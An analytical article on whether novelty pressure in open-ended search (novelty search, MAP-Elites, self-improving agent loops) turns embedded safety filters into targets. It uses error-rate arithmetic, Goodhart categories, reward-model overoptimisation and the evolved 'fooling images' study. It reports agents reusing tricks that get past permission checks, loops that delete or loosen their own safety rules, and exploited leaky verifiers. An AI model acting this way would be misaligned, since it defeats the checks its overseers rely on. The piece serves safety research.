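# Novelty pressure as adversarial search against built-in safety classifiers

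## Open-ended search, archives and safety filters

Open-ended search is a family of computational methods that repeatedly generate candidates, evaluate them and store some of them, with no final goal at which the process stops. The candidates can be pictures, robot controllers, computer programs or, in recent work, whole AI agents. These methods usually include some form of *novelty pressure*, meaning any rule that favours a candidate because it differs from those already found. Where candidates might do harm, builders often add a safety classifier to the search loop to reject the dangerous ones. One argument is that novelty pressure turns the search into an unintended attack on this classifier, because the search will produce candidates unlike the classifier's training data and keep those the classifier wrongly accepts.

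How strong the argument is depends on how these loops decide what to keep, and on where in the loop the classifier sits.

### Searching without a goal

Most search algorithms follow an objective function, a score that rises as a candidate gets closer to the goal. This fails when the goal is deceptive, meaning the path to it leads through candidates that score badly. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, built a simple case of this with a simulated robot in a maze where some dead ends come close to the exit. A search that rewards closeness to the exit tends to settle in these dead ends because robots there score well.

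Their alternative, novelty search, drops the objective and scores each candidate by how far its behaviour lies from behaviour already seen. The experimenter first has to reduce behaviour to something measurable. In the maze it was the spot where the robot stood when its time ran out. The score, which Lehman and Stanley call sparseness, is the mean distance from a candidate to its nearest neighbours:

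ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new candidate, μ₁ to μₖ are the k candidates whose behaviour is most like its own, and dist is the chosen measure of difference. In the maze, dist is the straight-line distance between two robots' end points. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. If k were 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours ended 2, 3 and 4 units away would score 3, and one whose nearest neighbours ended 20, 22 and 24 units away would score 22, even if it was no nearer the exit.

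The neighbours come from the current population and from an *archive*, a permanent store of earlier candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. A new candidate enters the archive if its sparseness exceeds a threshold, which falls when too few candidates get in and rises when too many do. The highest-scoring candidates reproduce with random changes. The method differs from a random walk because the archive records where the search has been, so returning to an old area scores low.

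Novelty search can find the exit because it eventually exhausts simpler behaviors. Early robots drive into a wall and stop. Driving into a different wall counts as new, but once the search has used up the ways of hitting walls, a robot can only do something new by getting past them. The search also keeps skills that the distance score would have discarded, and later robots can build on them. On the harder of two mazes, novelty search found a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for the goal-seeking version of the same algorithm and 4 for a version that selected parents at random. On the easier maze, novelty search and goal-seeking both always succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations.

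The maze is a slightly favourable test of the method. There are endlessly many possible robot controllers, but every robot has to stop somewhere inside the same walls, so the space of behaviours is small enough to fill. In richer settings, the results depend much more on how difference is measured. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent can satisfy a hand-written novelty formula with a stream of trivial solutions that differ only superficially. It instead asks a language model which tasks a person would find interesting to learn next.

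Pure novelty search also does not select for quality. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010) extends it by requiring candidates to meet fixed criteria of viability, and finds that this solves mazes more consistently than novelty search alone. Many later systems also require candidates to be both new and good enough, in some form.

### MAP-Elites on a small grid

Another repair is *quality-diversity search*, which looks for many candidates that are each good of their kind and differ from one another. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first full description of its best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites. The user picks a measure of performance and a few features, together called the *descriptor*, in which candidates should vary. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells, and each cell keeps only the best candidate found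 so far within its ranges, called the *elite*.

Suppose the candidates are walking robots, performance is speed, and the descriptor is height and weight. After a first batch of random designs the archive might look like this, with speeds in metres per second:

| | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.9 | empty |
| Medium | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Tall | empty | 1.1 |

Each round then runs as follows.

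1. The algorithm picks an elite at random, say the tall, heavy robot.
2. It copies the design and mutates the copy. The change happens to shorten the legs.
3. It evaluates the new robot in a simulator, recording both its speed, 1.4, and its descriptor, medium and heavy.
4. It looks up the cell for that descriptor. The occupant manages only 1.2, so the newcomer replaces it and the algorithm discards the old robot.

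The offspring competes in the cell that matches its own features, which may differ from its parent's cell. Mouret and Clune see this as an advantage because the best way to evolve a good medium-height robot may be from a tall ancestor.

Now suppose the next mutation produces a short, heavy robot with a speed of 0.3. It is the slowest in the archive, but its cell was empty, so it stays and may become a parent. A short, light robot with a speed of 0.8 would be discarded, because the archive already holds a faster one of that kind. The novelty pressure in MAP-Elites comes from the empty cells, which accept a robot of any speed. Some cells may stay empty permanently, either because no such robot is physically possible or because the search never finds one.

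### From robots to agents

*Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, lists Google's program-writing system AlphaEvolve and the search for adversarial prompts during the development of Meta's Llama 3 among recent uses of MAP-Elites. In systems like AlphaEvolve, a language model replaces random mutation by reading an existing program and writing a changed one. *RankEvolve* (2026), which evolves search-engine algorithms this way, keeps programs in a grid organized by code length and edit distance from the rest of the population. A new program enters a cell only if the cell is empty or the program scores higher than the one already there.

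The program can itself be an AI agent. An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold* (also called a harness), which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a language model write new agents in code. The model reads an archive that starts with known designs, describes an idea for an agent, implements it, and reviews its own draft twice to check that it is new. The system then tests the agent on sample tasks and adds it to the archive with its score. The archive has no grid, and the novelty pressure comes largely from a prompt instruction to design "interestingly new" agents. Earlier designs still served as stepping stones. On a set of visual puzzles, the best agent combined ideas that first appeared in the fifth, eleventh and twelfth rounds.

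Other systems let the agent rewrite its own code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys a line of these systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an archive of coding agents grows like a family tree. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised a small open model's score on the programming benchmark Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by evolving only the scaffold. Loops with an archive differ in how hard they push for novelty. The Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, chooses parents mainly by how well they and their descendants have done on tasks.

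### Safety filters and their errors

An *embedded safety filter* is a classifier, judge or test inside the loop whose verdict affects which candidates survive. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, describe a coding agent that happens to find a way around a permission check, stores the trick as a reusable skill, earns a high task score with it and reuses it later. An embedded filter that checks security at the point of selection could stop the agent from keeping the trick. A *held-out evaluator* checks the results of the search but never influences the search itself.

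Any such filter can make two kinds of error, and the standard terms for them come from biometrics. NIST defines the *false accept rate (FAR)* as the proportion of wrongful identity claims that a system incorrectly confirms, and the *false reject rate* as the proportion of truthful claims that it incorrectly denies. For a safety filter, a *false acceptance* is an unsafe candidate that the filter passes as safe, and a *false rejection* is a safe candidate that it turns away. If the filter compares a danger score with a cut-off, a stricter cut-off reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

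The false acceptance rate is a fraction of the unsafe candidates and the false rejection rate is a fraction of the safe ones, and these denominators are easy to mix up. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe, a filter with a false acceptance rate of 5% and a false rejection rate of 10% passes 5 unsafe candidates and 810 safe ones, so about 0.6% of what it passes is unsafe. If the loop drifts until half of the 1,000 candidates are unsafe, the same filter, with both rates unchanged, passes 25 unsafe candidates and 450 safe ones, and the unsafe share rises to about 5%.

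That calculation holds the error rates fixed, but they are fixed only for candidates like the ones on which they were measured. A candidate is *out of distribution* when it is unlike the examples from which the classifier learned. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that image recognition systems correctly identified cows on alpine pasture but missed or misclassified cows on a beach. The measured accuracy applied to cows on grass, so more photographs of alpine cows would not have exposed the problem.

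### Four positions for a filter

The simplest way to use a filter is as a **gate** that rejects any candidate that fails. In Ren and colleagues' rule for self-rewriting agents, the new scaffold replaces the old one if the verifier returns 1, and otherwise the old one stays. The search therefore gets only one bit per candidate, pass or fail. Not every gate is a safety filter. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) compares ten gate rules for agents that edit their own instructions. The simplest accepts any edit that helps the agent solve more tasks. Others also reject an edit if the new version causes harm that the old one did not.

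Some gates keep the candidates that fail. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes a version of MAP-Elites with one archive for candidates that satisfy the constraints and another for those that do not. The algorithm alternates between the two archives when choosing parents and ranks the failed candidates by how close they come to passing, so the gate also serves partly as a search objective.

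A designer can build the safety filter into the score that the search maximises, typically by subtracting a penalty for danger from the points for performance. This merges the usefulness of an update with the safety evidence required before the system commits to it, which *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) represents with separate symbols. The search then gets graded feedback on danger, whereas a gate gives only a yes or a no. But high performance can also make up for danger, so a candidate with 90 points for performance and a penalty of 10 beats a harmless one with 75. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tested a penalty of this kind on language models undergoing further training by self-evolution. Without any safety mechanism, one model's safety score fell from 99.04% to 69.85%. Adding a safety reward model that penalised unsafe outputs slowed the decline but did not stop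 it, and the gains in capability shrank as well.

A filter can also supply **feedback that the generator reads**. This position hardly existed when mutation was random, because random mutation cannot use an explanation as a language model can. In *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a checking agent inspects proposed edits to a scaffold for shortcuts, such as pasting the answers to failed test questions into the files. When it rejects an edit, it explains why in plain language, and the agent that proposed the edit revises it. An honest proposer learns from the explanation what to fix, but one trying only to pass the check would learn what to disguise. The filter in *HarnessEvolve* is also a gate, and such combinations are natural.

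Finally, whatever other position the filter holds, it may be **code that the candidates can edit**, so that the search varies its rules too. *Ouroboros* (2026), which describes a coding agent that develops itself, counts changes to prompts, tests and review rules among those that matter for security. So and colleagues measured what can happen to editable safeguards, using an agent that held notes with login details, some belonging to other users, and four written rules against misusing them. In each generation the experimenters proposed deleting one rule, and a gate decided whether the deletion stood. When the gate checked only task success, five of six loops ended with an agent that misused credentials in more than 5% of trials, and four of the six had no rule left. The test batches did not reveal the danger in advance, because removing a rule caused almost no visible harm as long as one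 good rule remained.

The deletions in those loops were inserted deliberately. When So and colleagues asked a language model to make the instructions cheaper and let it rewrite them freely, it loosened the checks inside the rules and seldom removed a whole rule. Tested one at a time, the rewritten rules let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals.

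## The argument step by step, with a worked example

The argument that an open-ended loop attacks its own safety filter has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Novelty pressure moves candidates away from familiar ones, including the examples from which the filter learned.
2. A learned filter makes more false acceptances among unfamiliar candidates.
3. The loop stores the candidates that pass and breeds new ones from them.
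4. So false acceptances accumulate in the archive.

Premise 3 describes the loop's design, so anyone can check it by reading the code. Premises 1 and 2 are empirical, and either can be false for a particular system.

Novelty pressure favours difference from what the search has already found, and the filter's training data may well cover an area that this search has not visited, so Premise 1 is not true by definition. The archive and the filter may also use different features. If a robot archive sorts designs by height and weight while the filter measures the force on each joint, the search could fill every cell without producing a force that is unfamiliar from the filter's training data.

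According to *Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective*, novelty search behaves in the long run like uniform random search. If it samples the whole behaviour space evenly, then whether premise 1 is true depends on how much of that space the filter's training examples covered. If they covered nine tenths of it, about one in ten of the behaviours sampled would be unfamiliar to the filter, compared with about nine in ten if they covered only one tenth.

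Premise 2 also requires errors that lean towards false acceptance. The photographs of cows on beaches show that accuracy can drop on inputs unlike the training data, but the added errors could all be false rejections. A filter that rejects whatever it fails to recognise would make fewer false acceptances on unfamiliar inputs. There is some reason to expect false acceptances, because a filter that learned to spot particular signs of danger will pass a danger that shows none of them. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, repeats a related caution from earlier work on reward design. Designers write a score with the training situations in mind, so the score should be trusted only in situations like those.

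### Creativity against control

The argument is a narrow version of a broader worry about open-ended search. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a "fundamental tension between creativity and control". Designers of an ordinary search specify the result they want, while designers of an open-ended search set up incentives they hope will produce good results, which is more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

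Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, which is what the designer wants and implicitly includes doing no harm, from the explicit incentives that drive the search. Agents that can learn may also develop incentives of their own. An embedded safety filter is an attempt to write part of the ideal objective into the explicit incentives, and a false acceptance is a case where the filter allows something the ideal objective rules out.

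The paper does not conclude that control is hopeless, and its evidence from biology is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and failed to control the pest. The paper offers few confident recommendations, but it poses a problem that is harder than filtering. This problem, which it calls selective discovery, is how to find good candidates without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. A filter that judges a robot by running it is too late if the run breaks the robot.

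Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) formalize the worry in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. They call a system open-ended if its products stay both novel and learnable to an observer, who watches them up to time t and forms a predictive state, Mₜ. The products are novel if, for an observer who stops learning at t, every later product is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict. They are learnable if an observer who has watched for longer predicts them better. Learnability rules out television static, which stays unpredictable however long anyone watches.

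They then define the estimated risk of a future product A as the harm h that the observer expects from it:

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

A product is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a threshold ε. Safety certification fails if, for some times t < t′ < t*,

Rₜ(Aₜ′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aₜ*) > ε.

The condition means that an earlier product falls within the limit and a later one exceeds it, so approving the first does not establish that the second is within the limit. This defines a failure but does not prove that failures must happen, because novelty here refers to how hard a product is to predict, not how harmful it is. A system that composed endlessly surprising melodies could meet the definition of open-endedness without ever hurting anyone.

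The condition also describes a milder problem than a fooled filter. Both risks in it are estimates from the same state Mₜ, so an observer at time t would already rate the later product as too dangerous. A false acceptance is a product with low estimated risk but high actual harm. Finding out how often a loop stores such products requires the filter's error rates.

### The unsafe share of what gets through

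Let p be the proportion of new candidates that are unsafe, b the false acceptance rate and a the false rejection rate. Out of all candidates, a fraction pb are unsafe and pass. The safe candidates make up 1 − p, and the filter passes a fraction 1 − a of them. The unsafe share of accepted candidates is therefore

pb / (pb + (1 − p)(1 − a)).

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any real system.

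| | Unsafe rate p | False acceptance b | False rejection a | Unsafe share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar territory | 2% | 5% | 5% | 0.11% |
| Unfamiliar territory | 10% | 40% | 5% | 4.5% |

Suppose a full archive has 1,000 cells. Early in the search, 900 cells hold familiar candidates and 100 hold unfamiliar ones, so the expected number of unsafe elites is 900 × 0.11% + 100 × 4.5%, or about 5. If unfamiliar candidates with better scores then displace familiar ones until they fill 900 cells, the expected number rises to about 40. A builder who kept testing the filter on the original kind of example would measure a 5% error rate throughout.

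The unsafe share rises for two reasons: unfamiliar candidates are more often unsafe, and the filter is less accurate on them. If only the first were true, the filter would keep its 5% false acceptance rate, the unsafe share in unfamiliar territory would be 0.58%, and the later archive would hold about 5 unsafe elites instead of 40. If only the second were true, the share would be 0.85%. The two effects roughly multiply. The unsafe share also depends heavily on which kind of error the filter makes. A cautious filter with a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 50% in unfamiliar territory would let the unsafe share reach only 0.22%, but it would reject half the safe novelties.

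The calculation is too simple because it treats each elite as a random draw from the accepted candidates. An unsafe shortcut may well score higher than honest work and so become its cell's elite. In the extreme case, where any unsafe candidate beats every safe one and each cell receives 20 accepted candidates, the chance of an unsafe elite is about 2% in a familiar cell and 60% in an unfamiliar one. If being unsafe instead lowers a candidate's score, the true figures fall below 5 and 40.

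It also leaves out inheritance, which premise 3 introduces. Suppose that in unfamiliar territory, 10% of the offspring of safe parents are unsafe, as before, but so are 80% of the offspring of unsafe parents. If each generation breeds from the accepted members of the last and the filter's error rates stay constant, the unsafe share of accepted members rises from 4.5% and levels off near 6.8%. Unsafe members accumulate beyond that level only if the search keeps reaching territory where the filter does worse.

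### Three effects and four filter positions

In the worked example, the filter performs worse only because the candidates it receives change. This is distribution shift, and the filter's verdicts don't contribute to it. The novelty rule alone would move the search toward unfamiliar candidates even if the loop ignored the filter.

Selection can also favor errors, even among familiar kinds of candidates. Some candidates deserve their high scores and others owe them to a mistake in the evaluation, and selection keeps both. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) describe how this affects MAP-Elites when a candidate's score varies between evaluations. A candidate with a lucky first evaluation becomes an elite, and since the standard algorithm does not test it again, it stays until a candidate with a higher score replaces it. The final archive can consist mostly of lucky candidates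 that would get mediocre scores if they were evaluated again.

A safety judge whose verdicts vary has the same weakness. If it wrongly passes a certain exploit 5% of the time, and the loop submits 20 close variants with independent verdicts, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. Averaging several verdicts on each candidate would reduce these errors, but it would not fix a blind spot that produces the same wrong verdict every time.

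The third effect is learning from repeated verdicts, which changes the source of new candidates so that later ones are more likely to pass. A language model that reads the reasons for each rejection can adapt within a few attempts. A population can also adapt without reading the reasons, because features that help parents pass become more common among their offspring.

All three have counterparts in work on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms. The extremal form matches distribution shift, because selection pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The regressional form matches selection for error, because selecting by an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. In the adversarial form, an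 agent with its own goals undermines the measure. This fits a population of robots less well than a language model that learns to get past a judge. The causal form covers interventions on the measure itself, such as a teacher changing the grades or, similarly, an agent editing its own safety checks.

Which effects occur depends on where the filter sits in the loop.

| Filter position | Distribution shift | Selection for error | Learning from verdicts |
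|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Yes | Only at the cut-off | Slow, through which parents survive |
| Part of the score | Yes | Continual | Yes, from graded scores |
| Feedback the generator reads | Yes | Only if the verdict also decides what survives | Yes, and potentially fast, from explanations |
| Code the candidates can edit | Yes, and the filter changes too | Yes, including for edits that make the filter lenient | Possible but unnecessary, since an edit can remove the check |

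Once a candidate clears a safety gate, it gains nothing from looking safer still, but a penalty in the score keeps rewarding candidates that look safer. If two candidates perform equally well and are equally dangerous, but the filter underestimates the danger of one by five points, that one wins the cell, and the next candidate can win by causing an underestimate of six.

### Evidence from over-optimised reward models

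The closest measurements of these effects come from reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer and whose scores then guide a language model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the person with a large "gold" reward model, so they could check the true preference as often as they liked. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's choices, then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy. The simplest method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score.

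The proxy score kept rising as they optimised harder. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For the keep-the-best method it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original ones. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and optimisation beyond that point loses ground. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores.

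Gao and colleagues use the Goodhart categories to explain why the gold score fell. If well-behaved random noise were the proxy's only fault, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. If the noise had a quarter of the variance of the true quality, for example, each extra point of proxy score would still raise the gold score by 0.8 points. Since the gold score did fall, they expect that the main cause was answers moving outside the proxy's training distribution. This is good but indirect support for premise 2, because they inferred the cause from the shape of the curve and studied a model of preferences rather than a safety filter.

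Later work shows that the decline is common but not inevitable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds over-optimisation in several training methods and in systems that only select among finished answers. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyse mathematically what happens to a goal as the required score on an imperfect measure rises without limit. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps improving, even though the measure becomes useless for ranking the candidates that pass. They call this case benign. In another example, where errors are occasionally enormous and tend to be largest when the goal is low, raising the required score drives the goal to its minimum. So under pressure, a filter that is often slightly wrong may do less harm than one that is nearly always right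 but occasionally very wrong.

How much optimisation a measure can withstand also depends on how much data it was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Here M is the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the KL divergence the optimiser may use. Once K exceeds log M, raising it further brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

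Useful optimisation grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling it requires squaring that number, for instance from a thousand to a million. These experiments did not test whether safety filters behave the same way. If they did, a filter inside a loop that never stops would need exponentially more training data to remain effective as the optimisation continued.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which the most capable optimisers cause catastrophe by maximising a fixed, outcome-based objective, while simple or random behaviour stays safe. The danger comes from competence, which suggests that a strong language model is harder to filter than random mutation. But the result assumes one fixed objective, and many open-ended loops have none. Lehman had already left open whether divergent search without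 an explicit objective raises the same safety problems as ordinary machine learning.

### Can a gate steer the search towards its own errors?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that a gate is safe from attack. Reward models give graded scores, which an optimiser can follow towards the models' mistakes. A gate returns only pass or fail, so the result doesn't show how close a rejected candidate came or whether an accepted one deserved to pass. On this view, the search finds false acceptances only by chance, and "attack" is an exaggeration. And if the gate applies an exact rule instead of a learned judgement, there are no errors to find.

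The first half of this objection is partly right. The worked example needs only a higher error rate in unfamiliar territory, not steering, to produce its 40 unsafe elites. Goodhart effects don't require graded scores either. In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator permits every state whose measure clears a threshold, and this alone produces both the regressional and the extremal form. The conclusion therefore still holds, but the objection weakens the comparison with a deliberate attack.

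The comparison still partly holds, because the novelty rule gives the search a direction even though the gate does not. The rule steers the search away from candidates already in the archive. If the archive holds only accepted candidates, the accepted region gradually fills up, and the remaining novel candidates lie near the filter's boundary or beyond it.

Novelty search scores a candidate by its sparseness, which is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours in the archive. Suppose behaviour is a position on a line and the archive holds one accepted candidate at each whole number from 0 to 10. The filter is supposed to reject everything from 11 upwards. With k = 4, a new candidate at 5.5 has neighbours on both sides, at distances of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.5, so it scores 1. A candidate at 10.5 has neighbours on one side only and scores 2. A dangerous candidate at 12 that the filter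 wrongly passes scores 3.5, so novelty search would choose it as a parent ahead of the other two.

Empty cells have this role in MAP-Elites. If every possible occupant of a cell is dangerous, a perfect filter would keep the cell empty. With an imperfect filter, p is 100% in that cell, so the formula gives an unsafe share of 100% for any false acceptance rate above zero. Lowering the rate without reaching zero only delays this outcome. At a false acceptance rate of 5% with independent errors, the probability that the cell is filled within 100 attempts is more than 99%. No safe candidate can then replace the occupant, however badly it performs.

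This reply is inferred from the rules of the algorithms, not measured, and several things could weaken it. If the loop also counts rejected candidates when it computes novelty, a candidate near the boundary has neighbours on both sides and loses its advantage. The original novelty search has an adjustable archive threshold, which could let the search accept smaller differences inside the safe region. Some behaviour spaces may also be too large for any realistic run to fill.

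*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) points out that behaviour space is usually bounded for physical robots. It hypothesises that the search keeps favouring evolvable individuals, roughly those whose offspring vary widely in behaviour, even after it reaches the limits of that space. If so, filling the space would not end the pressure, and the offspring of such parents would presumably land on the wrong side of a filter's boundary more often than most. An experimenter could test the reply directly by recording how close newly accepted candidates lie to the filter's cut-off as the archive fills.

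The second half of the objection, about exact rules, is correct when a rule coincides with the property it is meant to protect. Then b is zero and so is the unsafe share, however strange the candidates become. But a rule can measure something exactly and still measure the wrong thing. Lehman recounts how Karl Sims, a pioneer of evolved virtual creatures, rewarded forward motion in the hope of getting walkers. The motion was measured correctly, but the early results were tall, rigid bodies that fell forward.

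Users of AlphaEvolve have met the same problem in mathematics, where exact rules should be easiest to write. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports runs that exploited a "leaky verifier", which replaced a condition such as positivity everywhere with a discrete approximation, so a function could pass at every point it checked and still be negative in between. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the scoring procedure was fully deterministic, yet in the first few runs the evolved programs scored well by using clues about elapsed time that the mathematicians had accidentally left in the data. Revising the set-up until it matched the mathematical goal took the most time in that project.

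## Evolved images that fooled image classifiers

In 2014, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used MAP-Elites to evolve images for two image classifiers, and filled their archives with images that the classifiers mislabelled. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) reported that a network labelled some of these images as a lion or a starfish with near certainty, although people saw only static or abstract patterns. The researchers had hoped to produce recognisable pictures, not to attack the classifiers.

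The two classifiers determined which candidate pictures survived, as an embedded safety filter would, and anyone can check their errors by looking at the pictures. Neither classifier was itself a safety filter, since none of the pictures was dangerous.

### How the search worked

One classifier, AlexNet, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and misclassified 42.6% of test photographs. The other, LeNet, was trained to recognize handwritten digits on 60,000 examples from the MNIST dataset, and misclassified 0.94% of test digits.

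The archive had one cell for each class, and an image's score in a cell was the network's confidence that the image belonged to that class. Unlike in ordinary MAP-Elites, each new image competed in every cell and could win several. The network supplied both the descriptor and the score, so nothing else in the loop could correct its errors.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the search with two image encodings. The direct encoding stored one number per pixel for greyscale images and three per pixel for colour images. These images began as random noise, and each number mutated independently.

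The indirect encoding stored each picture as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Passing the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve makes the picture symmetrical, and passing it through a sine wave produces repeating stripes. One mutation can therefore change the whole picture in a regular way. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already used this encoding to breed pictures that both people and an ImageNet network could recognise, so the search could have found recognisable pictures too.

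### What the networks accepted

Both encodings fooled LeNet, the digit classifier, almost immediately. By 200 generations, its median confidence was 99.99% for images that look nothing like handwriting. Some images did share features with the digit LeNet assigned them. Those it classified as a 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those it classified as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

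Fooling the classifier was harder on ImageNet, and the encoding mattered much more. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives the figures for real photographs.

| Images shown to the ImageNet network | Median confidence |
|---|---|
| Real photographs, all | 60.3% |
| Real photographs, correctly classified | 86.7% |
| Evolved with CPPNs, 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
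| Evolved from raw pixels, 20,000 generations | 21.59% |

A confidence threshold would not have separated the CPPN images from real photographs. Median confidence was low for the raw-pixel images, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes the search still found static that scored at least 99%.

The CPPN images often contained some features of the target object. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell slightly. They inferred that the networks had learned small and medium-sized features of objects more than their overall structure. An image could win a cell with only the features that distinguish its class from the other 999.

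### Confidence far from the training data

The researchers' leading explanation is that the classifiers they attacked were *discriminative* models, which learn the probability of a label given an image, p(y|X). These models draw boundaries between classes that divide up the entire space of possible images, including the vast part that contains no photographs. The region classified as "lion" may therefore be far larger than the region that lions occupy, and an image deep inside it can score very highly.

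Even a classifier with one input and two classes can be more confident far from its training examples than at them. Suppose the training examples sit at x = −1 and x = 1, and the classifier's confidence in the second class is 1/(1 + e^(−3x)). Its confidence is 95% at x = 1 and 99.9994% at x = 4, where there were no training examples. This happens because confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundary between the classes, not how far it is from the examples.

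Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved more generally that a classifier built from ReLUs becomes almost 100% confident far enough from the origin in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the network. ReLUs are units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. A straight line outward from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on the scores change at constant rates, and the lead of the fastest-growing score increases without limit, so the confidence in that class approaches 100%. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs can't catch these cases.

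The theorem does not strictly cover the fooling images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot move outward forever. It does not cover every classifier either. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far from their data.

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model might be harder to fool, because it also estimates p(X), the probability of the image itself, and could discount a confident label on an improbable image. They could not test this at ImageNet scale with the models of 2015. Hein and colleagues report that by 2018 other researchers had found generative models that assigned high probability to inputs unlike their training data.

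### Retraining, a second network and an ensemble

The researchers then tried to repair the classifiers. They added a new class, "fooling images", to the training data, filled it with evolved images, trained a new network on this data and ran the search again. On digits, they repeated this process up to a fifteenth network. Fooling images made up about a quarter of that network's training data, but the search still produced images that it classified with a median confidence of 99.15%. The median had dipped to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but recovered each time.

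On ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The researchers suspected this was because CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. The defence worked only when they gave the new class about seven times as many images as any other. The digit results dipped and then recovered, so the effect of a second or third round on ImageNet remains unknown.

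The repaired network had partly learned to recognise the generator. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder in the class for CPPN images. If used as a filter in a loop that breeds pictures with CPPNs, it would reject many good candidates along with the bad ones.

Another defence is to check the label against a second network, which worked better when the two networks had less in common. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting values, the second gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images evolved against the first. For digit networks the figure was 46.0%. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on 20.7% or 17.3% of the images, depending on which network the images were evolved against. Both rates are still far above the roughly 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

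High confidence transferred between networks less well than the label did. Only 6.1% of the ImageNet images scored at least 99% confidence on both of the similar networks, although most of the ImageNet images would not have reached 99% on the network they were evolved on either. For the digit networks, the figure was 27.3%.

In those tests the second network was outside the search loop, like a held-out evaluator. The researchers also ran the search with three networks inside the loop, using their average confidence as the score. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, which means each network gave those images at least 70%. The median across all classes was 65.2%, so the ensemble made the search harder. The three networks were less varied than their number suggests, because one of them, CaffeNet, closely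 resembles AlexNet.

### The part that diversity played

Nguyen and colleagues wrote that evolving images for a single class gave the same results, though they did not publish the data. They also reached 99.99% confidence by gradient ascent, which uses the network's internals to adjust one image directly and keeps no archive. Selection for a high score was therefore enough to fool the networks, without any need for diversity. The experiment is good evidence that selection favours a classifier's errors, but weaker evidence about novelty pressure.

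The archive still helped. The researchers chose MAP-Elites because it needs less computation than a separate search for each class. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a related image-breeding system in which images that scored high in one class had often evolved from images in other, seemingly unrelated classes. The archive also produced many varied errors in a single run. Separate runs found different images for the same class, so a defender who patches one kind of fooling image should expect others.

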